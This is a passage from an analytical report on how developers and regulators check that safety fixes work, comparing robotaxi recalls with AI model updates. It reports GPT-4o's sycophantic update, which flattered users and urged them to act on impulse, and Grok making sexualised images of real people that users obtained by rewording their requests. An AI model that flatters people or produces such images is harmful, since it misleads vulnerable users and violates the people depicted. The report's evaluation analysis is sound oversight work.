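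Some of the 11 may have had causes that the remedy was not meant to address. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-13090* (2025), for example, a car had stopped for a closed gate and was creeping forward when the gate began to swing towards it. This explanation is less plausible for the collisions with chains, since Waymo named chains in the recall. It is also less plausible for the Los Angeles collision in NHTSA's *Report 30270-11467* (2025), in which a car stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it.

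The update may nevertheless have helped. Waymo's recall report lists nine collisions between late February and mid-December 2024 that NHTSA had not already cited, about one a month. The later crash reports include ten from April to November 2025, slightly more than one a month. But the fleet was growing quickly, with 672 vehicles covered by the pole recall in June 2024 and 3,067 by the school-bus recall in December 2025. If the fleet was on average twice as large in the later period, monthly collisions per car fell by about a third.

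With so few collisions, chance could easily produce a drop of that size. Both counts may also be too low. The earlier one leaves out any collisions NHTSA had already cited from the same months, and the higher reporting thresholds of June 2025 may have excluded some of the later ones.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 July 2025 without further action. *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the agency cited the pole and gate recalls and its analysis of the available data. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives the totals as 367 reports, 109 crashes and one injury. By then, at least six of the post-update collisions with gates and chains had happened. Closing the case was defensible because these collisions were so minor, but it did not mean NHTSA had found that they had stopped.

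### Checking a simulator against the road

A simulator may reproduce individual scenes well and still predict the wrong incident rate. Developers can check this by running the old software through a realistic mix of simulated situations and comparing the result with that software's record on the road. If the invented company's simulator produces 2 cut-offs per 10,000 turns, it matches the cars' actual rate. A match is encouraging, but engineers can also produce one by adjusting the simulator to fit the road data.

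A harder test is whether the simulator predicts the effect of a change. Suppose it predicted that three earlier updates would cut incidents by 80, 60 and 90 percent, but incidents on the road fell by 40, 30 and 45 percent. The company should then expect the next update to cut incidents by about half as much as the simulator predicts. For a fair comparison, it has to record each prediction before release, and it should also publish the ones that turned out wrong.

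Road results can confirm a simulated result only if they reflect the software alone. Zoox told NHTSA that two braking faults in its test cars had not recurred after 28 April 2024. Zoox had introduced interim measures for them on 25 and 29 April, but did not update the cars' software until 30 July. The period without a recurrence therefore began three months before the update, and using it to confirm a simulated result would credit the update with the effect of the interim measures.

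Recalls show that passing a developer's tests does not guarantee that a fix will work on the road. Waymo released its school-bus fix "following successful validation", yet its cars kept passing school buses in Austin. But recalls are a poor sample for judging simulators in general, because a remedy that works attracts no further attention.

### From a passed test to less harm

A passed test is evidence that the known failure is gone under the tested conditions. To infer that the update reduces harm, we must also assume that those conditions represent the situations in which people get hurt, that the car behaves in traffic as it did in the test, and that the update does not cause comparable harm elsewhere.

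A rough calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions:

net reduction = (share of incidents the tests cover × proportion of those prevented on the road) − (new incidents ÷ old incidents)

Suppose fast electric bicycles were involved in 28 of the invented company's 40 cut-offs, or 70 percent, and the tests cover only that kind of cut-off. If the update prevents 90 percent of those on the road, it removes 63 percent of all cut-offs. If it also causes four rear-end crashes over the same amount of driving, the net reduction is 53 percent, counting a crash as no worse than a cut-off. The update could have this result even if it passed every test.

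The share of harm that the tests cover is often the weakest part of the calculation. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to its school-bus fault, so a perfect repair would have prevented at most 12 of Austin's first 19 violations, or 63 percent.

Between August and early December 2025, Zoox identified 62 occasions on which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The crossings had several causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November dealt with only "a portion" of the events, and Zoox had to release another on 19 December. If Zoox had published how many of the 62 crossings had each cause, and how many came after the first update, outsiders could have predicted each update's effect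 and then checked the prediction.

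## How have developers checked fixes to chatbots and other AI models?

OpenAI has published figures showing that its safety updates changed what ChatGPT writes, but those figures do not show whether fewer people were harmed. In January 2026, xAI limited the images its chatbot Grok would make. Most of the evidence on whether the limits worked came from journalists, campaigners and a Dutch court case, and it showed that Grok could still do much of what xAI had promised to stop.

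Chatbot fixes should be easier to check than robotaxi fixes in one respect, because incidents build up quickly. If a chatbot fails badly in one conversation in 100,000, it takes 4.9 million conversations to produce the 49 or so incidents needed to detect a halving of the rate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so OpenAI could collect that many conversations in less than a day. But chatbot incidents are harder to recognise than a car passing a school bus, which a camera can record, because a reply that encourages someone's delusion may look kind.

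### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its replies were too focused on pleasing the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the replies also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

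The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test prompts run before release, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

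OpenAI's A/B test compared versions of the model at the same time, which car makers seldom do with their fixes, but it gave the wrong result. OpenAI judged the versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People often enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model can do better on all of these measures. Testing more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result without correcting it.

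The same kind of feedback had helped cause the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, and for this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those measures. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

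### What the return to the old version restored

Returning to an earlier version is the easiest kind of fix to trust, because the developer already knows how that version behaves with real users. OpenAI reported that all GPT-4o traffic was on the old version by 2 May, which supports the claim that the fix reached the affected systems. The behaviour introduced by the update had probably gone too. The risk of new harm was low, although users lost whatever the update had improved.

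But the version OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic. The company acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and it described the restored version only as "more balanced". It gave no rate of sycophantic replies for either version, so it is unknown how well the fix worked.

OpenAI had the data to calculate the change in sycophancy. Graders who did not know the dates could have scored random samples of conversations from the week before the update, the days when it was live and the week after its withdrawal. They would have had to treat the hours after Sunday's prompt change separately. If sycophancy rose with the update and fell again a few days later, few confounders could explain both changes, because they would have had to appear and disappear on the same dates. The 24-hour switch also put users on different versions at the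 same time, which could have provided a comparison group.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. These changes are sensible, but they apply to future updates and do not show how sycophantic the restored model was.

### ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

OpenAI published much more evidence for its 3 October 2025 update, which changed how GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, responds to people in distress. Before the update, the model sometimes affirmed delusions, handled suicidal thoughts badly or encouraged people to depend on it emotionally. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies and advising on the approach.

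OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that replies falling short of the company's standards became 65 to 80 percent less common. That headline comes from estimates of live conversations. OpenAI also ran automated tests and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with GPT-4o:

| Subject of the conversation | Fall in poor replies in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Poor replies in automated tests, August and October versions | Fall in poor replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
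|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73% and 8%, a fall of 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% and 9%, a fall of 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 50% and 3%, a fall of 94% | 42% |

The clinicians' figures in the last column show much smaller improvements, but they compare the October update with GPT-4o rather than with August's GPT-5. They therefore overstate the update's effect by clinicians' standards if clinicians would have rated August's GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o, and understate it if they would have rated it as worse. OpenAI did not publish a clinicians' comparison of the August and October versions, which would have been the most useful one.

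The results for suicide and self-harm are the most consistent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that poor replies fell by 47 and 44 percent on two older sets of self-harm tests. Together with the other three estimates, these reductions range from 44 to 65 percent. The estimates for psychosis and mania range from 39 to 89 percent, so the true figure is much less certain.

OpenAI also left out how often the model failed in live use. A 65 percent fall in poor replies could be from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. The difference matters because so many people are affected. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 750,000 people a week even with the 500 million users it had in April. If each received only one reply that needed care, a 7 percent failure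 rate would mean 52,500 poor replies a week, and a 0.7 percent rate would mean 5,250.

### Tests made from the old model's failures

OpenAI built its automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are good for checking whether known failures have been fixed, but they can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two chatbots each mishandle 100 of the same 10,000 conversations, with no failures in common. A test made from the first chatbot's failures would score the first at zero and the second at 100 percent, even though they are equally safe.

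OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. Like the reproduction tests engineers run on cars, the tests are mainly evidence that the model now behaves correctly where it used to fail. The estimates from live use are better evidence that failures became rarer per conversation.

All the automated results also depend on OpenAI's own definitions of a good reply. The company wrote detailed guides to desirable and undesirable behaviour, then used them to teach the model and to track its performance. If a guide wrongly favours some kind of reply, the model will learn to give it and will score well. The clinicians provide a partial check because they can disapprove of a reply that follows the guide. However, many experts from the same network also advised on the guides.

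### When graders get it wrong

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 71 to 77 percent of cases. Two graders who each misjudged 15 percent of replies at random would agree about 75 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), so errors of that size would be consistent with OpenAI's figures.

Random errors like these make a good fix look worse than it is. Suppose 40 percent of the old model's replies and 10 percent of the new model's are really unacceptable, a fall of 75 percent. Graders who are wrong 15 percent of the time would record:

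- old model: 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 43 percent
- new model: 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22 percent

The recorded fall would be only 49 percent, so some of the gap between the clinicians' results and OpenAI's other figures could come from disagreement among clinicians rather than a weaker fix.

An AI grader can make a more dangerous error, which is to miss more harmful replies after an update than before it. OpenAI uses language models to grade its automated tests because no team of clinicians could read so many replies. Suppose an update makes a chatbot mention a crisis line in every reply about suicide, and the AI grader tends to approve replies that mention one. If 20 percent of replies are harmful both before and after the update, but the grader catches 90 percent of the harmful ones before and only 50 percent after, the recorded rate falls from 18 percent to 10 percent, an apparent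 reduction of 44 percent.

Adding more test prompts would not correct this, since the grader would make the same mistake on each. Developers can correct it by having clinicians grade random samples of replies from both versions, without knowing which version each came from, and then calculating the AI grader's error rate separately for each version. OpenAI's announcement and addendum do not report how often the AI graders and the clinicians agreed.

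Counting replies instead of whole conversations can also hide failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations, but did not specify which of the two it counted. If one risky reply in 20 fails, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 such replies has a 64 percent chance of at least one failure.

### Finding one message in ten thousand

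To grade a chatbot's replies in live use, the developer first has to find the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 100 in every million. If a detector found 80 of those 100 and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other messages, it would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten flagged messages would be irrelevant.

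False alarms make it hard to estimate how common such conversations are, as OpenAI acknowledges. For judging a fix, the conversations that the detector misses are a bigger problem, because they may be the ones that the chatbot handles worst. In an invented example, 700 people tell a chatbot plainly that they are in crisis, and 300 only hint at it:

| | Poor replies before | Poor replies after | Fall |
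|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements (700) | 70 | 21 | 70% |
| Hints (300) | 150 | 150 | None |
| Everyone | 220 | 171 | 22% |

A detector that recognised only plain statements would make it appear that the fix had prevented 70 percent of poor replies, when it had prevented 22 percent. Developers can look for this error by having people read a random sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag. Because these events are so rare, that sample would have to be enormous, so it makes more sense to sample heavily from groups in which missed cases are likely, such as very long conversations late at night. Reading conversations also intrudes on people's privacy, which is a good reason to limit who reads them and how much they see.

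Users may also respond to the fix in ways that change the count. If people learn that mentioning suicide brings a stock reply and a phone number, some may stop mentioning it. The detector would then find fewer conversations about suicide, though nobody would be safer.

### What else changed that autumn

OpenAI made other changes to ChatGPT besides the October update. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced parental controls and a system that would send sensitive conversations to the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI was testing this routing by 28 September, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). OpenAI also expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks.

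Routing makes the live figures hard to interpret. If the system sends the most difficult messages to another model, the default model will give fewer poor replies even if it has not improved. OpenAI attributes the 65 percent reduction for psychosis and mania to the GPT-5 update, but says the reduction for suicide and self-harm followed both the improved model and "additional safeguards".

The automated tests avoid this problem because OpenAI ran the same prompts on the August and October versions, and the live figures are free of the bias in how OpenAI chose those prompts. Together they make it likely that the update substantially reduced poor replies, though neither reliably measures by how much. Randomising the order of the rollout would have given a more reliable figure.

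### Did the update make anything worse?

OpenAI tested the October version on other subjects, and most results were the same or better. Acceptable replies to sexually exploitative prompts, for example, rose from 78.5 to 91 percent. Results declined slightly for extremist material and some image prompts.

The model also became slightly less reliable on facts. In a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, its accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and its hallucination rate, or how often it made up an answer, rose from 49 to 52 percent. With so many questions, the rise in made-up answers is probably not just chance. This is a small drawback if the update protected people in crisis, but far more ChatGPT users want facts than are in crisis.

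A more serious gap is that these safety tests cannot detect excessive refusals, because their main score is the share of replies without disallowed material. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything would score 100 percent but be useless to a nurse asking about the signs of an overdose or a teenager trying to help a suicidal friend. To detect this harm, a developer also needs a set of acceptable prompts that resemble the dangerous ones. Both versions should answer these prompts, and any increase in refusals counts against the fix.

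OpenAI made a partial check of this kind in May 2026, when it introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reported that replies in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between them. These results are reassuring about ordinary conversations, but excessive refusals are most likely in conversations that merely look dangerous. User preferences had also misled OpenAI about GPT-4o.

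### Did Grok stop making sexualised images of real people?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which owned the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account on X to edit photographs of women and children to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses. Grok later stopped producing most of these images in public, but journalists could still get it to produce them in private.

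*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, and estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images over 11 days, but it also counted images of men and children, and its definition of "sexualised" included swimwear.

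The group estimated a total of 23,000 sexualised images of children from the 101 it found in a random sample of 20,000. If the group classified the images correctly, a count of 101 puts the total within about 20 percent of that estimate. But *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a narrower category than the one the group counted. An evaluation of the fix would have to use the same definition throughout.

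On 8 January, X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that the account could no longer edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying users too. Grok's app and website were not covered, according to Conger and colleagues. The most basic check of a fix is whether the affected systems have it, and in this case only some of them did.

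Outsiders began testing within days. Euronews (2026) reported on 21 January that the non-profit AI Forensics could still generate sexualised images of individuals. The most informative test was by nine Reuters journalists, who gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often stated that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters report, gives these results:

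| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The second result is better, but with so few requests the difference could easily be due to chance. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of the 24 cases where it produced no such image. In others it returned a generic error, gave no response or made an image of somebody else, any of which could have been a malfunction rather than the safeguards working.

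Reuters also put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined every time. The comparison shows that an image generator could pass the test. It does not measure how much xAI's fix achieved, because the journalists had no results from before xAI introduced the limits.

### Fewer public images, but an uncertain number of private ones

By April, the number of sexualised deepfakes that Grok posted on X appeared to have fallen significantly, according to NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*. NBC's reporters still found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women from the previous month. In the posts they reviewed, Grok refused or did not respond to many requests, none of the women were naked and nobody appeared to be a minor.

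The limits probably caused much of this fall, but not necessarily all of it. Requests had surged after Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted an image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. In the nine days before his post, Grok had made only 311,762 images of all kinds. Some users would have lost interest without any fix. To separate the effect of the limits from this loss of interest, an analyst would need the number of requests, which is the exposure here.

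The restriction to paying users also made the remaining problem harder to measure. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse images online, told NBC News that its analysts could not search behind Grok's paywall and so did not know what users were generating. Nobody outside the company can easily count the images that people make in the app or on the website. If public images fall, part of the reason may be that users have moved to making private ones, which they can still share elsewhere.

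In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted such images, which is evidence that xAI had not removed them all. It is weaker evidence about whether the limits on making new ones worked, because images online in June could have been made before January.

### What the court and regulators found

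A Dutch court considered whether the Grok fix had worked. Offlimits, a non-profit group that fights online sexual abuse, sued X and xAI and presented evidence that Grok could still make sexualised images of real people after the new safeguards. Cyprus Mail (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says xAI argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users. The group's director said the judges had found the safeguards insufficient after a demonstration on 9 March.

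The court held that the companies had failed to show that their measures worked, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Tech Policy Press quotes the court as saying that someone could apparently still generate a sexualised video on the day the companies "categorically" denied this was possible. The court also noted that xAI claimed both that Grok could no longer make child abuse images and that nobody could guarantee this completely.

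One successful demonstration disproves a claim that something is impossible, but it would be poor evidence against a more modest claim, such as that the safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts. xAI would have been in a stronger position if it had published such a figure and the tests supporting it.

Regulators have taken longer. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, called the January measures "a welcome development" but continued the investigation into X that it had opened three days earlier. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October. By then Ofcom had found a separate fault, which let some unverified accounts see pornography that X was supposed to hide from children. X changed its system at once, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding or describing any test of the change.

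The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service had assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigators may therefore have little evidence from the company about the risk before the fix, which they would need to judge what the fix changed.

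### Does a fix reach beyond the reported prompts?

The limits on Grok show that a fix can follow the wording of complaints too closely. After the January announcement, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In April, NBC News found that users were getting sexualised images by asking indirectly, without the notorious words.

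A developer who tested only the original requests would have concluded that the fix worked. To find out whether a fix generalises, testers need to request the same harmful result in different words, in other languages, through images and over several turns of conversation. The developer should report the results for familiar and unfamiliar requests separately. If the model refuses 98 percent of the familiar requests and 60 percent of the others, it has mostly learned to refuse the requests that prompted the fix.

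Malicious users make fixes to these models harder to check than fixes to self-driving cars. People who want a forbidden image will keep trying new requests until one works, whereas construction zones don't change in response to a Waymo software update. Their success rate can therefore rise after release even if the model stays the same. OpenAI tested its October update against known techniques for getting round safeguards, and the share of acceptable replies rose slightly in all four categories, for example from 92.6 to 95.7 percent for non-violent crime. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the update resists new techniques.

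### Does a fix survive the next update?

A later update can unintentionally undo a fix. In GPT-4o, for example, new reward signals weakened the effect of training that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. Each combined many smaller adjustments, so each could have disturbed behaviour that an earlier update had corrected.

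The best protection against old defects returning is to repeat the tests for all of them before each release. OpenAI has committed to doing this for sycophancy, and it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests in October 2025. But OpenAI warns that its definitions and methods will change, so future results may not be comparable with past ones. A drop in a score from 92 to 88 percent, for example, could mean that the model got worse or that the test got harder.

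A developer that has kept the old model can resolve this by running it and the new model on the same version of the test, as OpenAI did when it went back and tested the August version of GPT-5.

Outside testers usually cannot tell which version they are using. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed Grok's software between the two rounds of tests in January. X later said that its safeguards included "frequent model updates". The April findings may therefore concern quite different software from the version that xAI released in January, and repeating the Reuters test today would only test the current version. Such tests would be much more useful if developers published version numbers and dated lists of safety changes.

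### Harm that happens away from the chat

OpenAI's October figures support the claim that poor replies became rarer, but they do not show that fewer people hurt themselves. The company's clinicians judged whether replies were desirable. It is reasonable to expect that someone in crisis is safer with a reply the clinicians approve of, but the user may close the app, ignore the advice or turn to another chatbot, and OpenAI will not find out.

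National suicide statistics could not settle the question either, because many other things affect them and nobody knows which of the people who died had used ChatGPT. A more practical study would recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to different versions and ask about their wellbeing and use of health services over several months. The ethical limits on withholding a vehicle fix would apply here too. The study would also probably have to measure outcomes more common than death, such as distress or contact with a doctor.

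The link between output and harm is closer for Grok. A sexualised image posted in public can humiliate the person in it as soon as others see it, so a large fall in public images probably did reduce harm. But the number of images is an imperfect measure, since one picture that spreads around a school may do more damage than a hundred that nobody sees. People often do not know that such images of them exist, so complaints will miss many cases. X could measure the harm better by comparing, before and after each change to Grok, how many different people appear in the images, how many views each image gets and how long it stays online.

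## Which vehicle evidence rules would carry over to model updates?

Almost everything NHTSA requests in a recall query has a counterpart for AI models, and developers could often collect it more easily than carmakers can, but the law seldom requires them to. The main EU and Californian rules on AI require developers to report certain serious incidents, but not to prove that a correction worked. Medical-device rules come closer to requiring that proof, because manufacturers must check whether their corrective actions worked.

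### The two settings compared

NHTSA's letters to Tesla and Waymo are the best guide to what a regulator needs. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA defined the problem as a list of behaviours that anyone could recognise on video, such as passing a school bus while its stop arm is out. It also asked whether Waymo had withdrawn each older version of the software, and which relevant changes the company might make in the next 120 days.

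For AI models, the most detailed rules are in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| Evidence | For vehicles | For models | Does the model version exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect definition | A list of observable behaviours | A written rule for judging replies, with examples | Some developers have their own, but they share no common definition |
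| Installed version | Software version and installation date for each car | The model, system prompt and filters behind each reply | Developers can log this, but outsiders usually cannot see it |
| Exposure | Miles driven, or stopped school buses met | Relevant conversations or requests, by version | Developers can estimate it but rarely publish it |
| Incident reports | Crash reports, citations and complaints | Reports of serious incidents to a regulator | Only for some models and the gravest incidents |
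| Comparison group | Cars still waiting for the remedy | Users whom the developer randomly keeps on the old version | Developers run such tests but rarely publish them for safety fixes |
| Predicted effectiveness | The percentage of crashes each part should prevent | The expected percentage fall in harmful replies | Neither the EU code nor California's law requires one |
| Later changes to the remedy | A dated list of past and planned changes | A dated list of changes to the model, prompt and filters | Partly, through the EU code |

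The EU code's list of changes records how and why a developer has revised its safety report on a model, not every change to the model, so a small change to a system prompt might never appear in it. The developer sends the list to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and has to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What is easier with a model

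A developer can keep the old version and give both versions the same prompts, so differences in users or subject matter cannot affect the result. Suppose the old version fails on 80 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 30, and both fail on 20 of the same prompts. The update has fixed 60 failures and introduced 10. If it had made no real difference, each of those 70 prompts would have been equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, and a split of 60 to 10 would practically never happen. The 10 new failures also show where the update did damage, which can't be seen from the two overall failure rates.

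Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the developer should run each prompt several times. Long conversations are harder to repeat because the user's later messages were responses to the old version. Replaying a recorded drive has the same problem when a cyclist in the recording braked in response to the old software's driving.

Developers can also randomise users in an A/B test if they host the model on servers they control. Incidents then build up much faster than in a robotaxi fleet.

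This speed does not reduce the number of people the study puts at risk. Detecting a halving of the incident rate still takes about 49 incidents in the group without the fix, whether they occur over a day or a year. That may be acceptable during a rollout the developer needed anyway if people usually ignore the harmful replies, but not if one such reply could kill someone.

A developer can also update a hosted model everywhere at once, without waiting for owners to install anything. This is a large safety advantage, but it leaves no comparison group. To have one, the developer has to stage the rollout. Otherwise, it has to rely on prompt tests and a before-and-after comparison.

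### What is harder

People can agree much more easily on what counts as a crash than on what counts as a harmful reply. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident becomes serious enough to report. Precise definitions can also differ. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI "nudification" systems, covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok images that journalists and campaigners counted showed women in swimwear. An update could therefore stop Grok from producing anything the ban covers and still fail the journalists' tests.

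A school-bus camera can record what a Waymo does, but usually only the user and the developer can see what a chatbot wrote. Companies that sign the EU code must give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These evaluators can test how a model responds to their own prompts, but those tests don't show how often real users receive harmful replies.

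Developers can also change a hosted model without announcing it, so outsiders, like the journalists who tested Grok, may not know which version they are testing. An investigator can at least request a car's software version number.

Other firms build products on the same model, sometimes adding their own instructions and filters or using an older version. A fix in the developer's own chatbot may not reach these products. To calculate the overall fall in incidents, the developer needs to know how people use them, and the other firms may be unable or unwilling to share that information.

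The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot update the copies people already have or count how many remain in use, so there is no meaningful completion rate. The nudification rules allow for this by making the duty to correct a system depend on what is reasonable given how the company released it, which is fair to developers but leaves the faulty copies just as dangerous.

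### What AI law requires after a failure

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in some products that already have their own safety laws. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 20* requires a company to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that does not comply with the Act. If the system presents a risk, the company must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

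*Article 72* requires companies to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. This data could reveal that a correction had failed, and the company would then have to correct the system again. But the article does not require incident rates from before and after the correction. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for companies' monitoring plans, and it would do well to request those rates there.

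*Article 73* requires a company to report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The Commission's draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the software version, the number of users affected and the action taken. The company must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. The form has no field for how many people used the system without an incident or whether incidents became rarer after the correction.

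The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, so companies have time to prepare. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 20 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Developers who follow the code must submit a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and update it at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The final report is due within 60 days after that.

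The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* treats an incident as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. It does not require the developer to show that the measures worked, so the four-weekly updates can stop just as evidence about the fix begins to arrive.

The code contains suitable standards of evidence, but it applies them to model evaluations. It recommends using large enough samples, controlling for confounders, keeping graders unaware of which version they are judging, and reporting how often graders agree. The Commission could ask for the same standards in the final incident report without inventing a new method.

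California's law covers fewer incidents and requires less information about them. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model that injures someone and certain kinds of deception by a model also count. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's sexualised images would not normally qualify.

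An incident report in California must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to describe the correction or its results. Large developers must publish their approach to having outsiders assess whether their safeguards against catastrophic risks work, but the law sets no method or minimum result. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks. That could deter a developer from announcing a fix it knew had failed, although the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

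The public will learn little about individual fixes from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and from January 2027 its annual summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

The EU's nudification ban, which began to apply in December 2026, comes closest to requiring proof. Under its preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of generating banned material, and account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. xAI would therefore need to do more than announce that it had limited Grok. But a preamble only guides how courts and regulators interpret a law, and this one does not specify how large a reduction is sufficient or who should test it.

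### What medical-device makers must check

Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied a quality rule that incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). ISO 13485 Expert, a website about the standard, explains that manufacturers must find the cause of a fault, act to prevent it from recurring and verify that the action worked. They must also act without undue delay and check that the correction has no adverse effects, according to *ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE*.

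Together, these duties cover most of what is missing from AI law. FDA inspectors can check whether manufacturers meet them, and FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) includes corrections and removals among the practices inspectors assess. Manufacturers must also notify the agency of certain corrections and track some high-risk devices, according to NAMSA's *FDA QMSR*. Tracking helps them find devices that still need a correction, and version logs would help developers do the same for models.

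However, the standard does not prescribe a statistical test, and a company can treat the check as a formality. OpenRegulatory's *List of CAPAs*, a template for recording corrective actions, includes a sample entry about a missing safety officer. The measure of effectiveness is a year without a related problem, but the sample company opened the case on 23 January 2021 and closed it seven days later. A rule that requires a check should also prevent companies from closing the case before they have the result.

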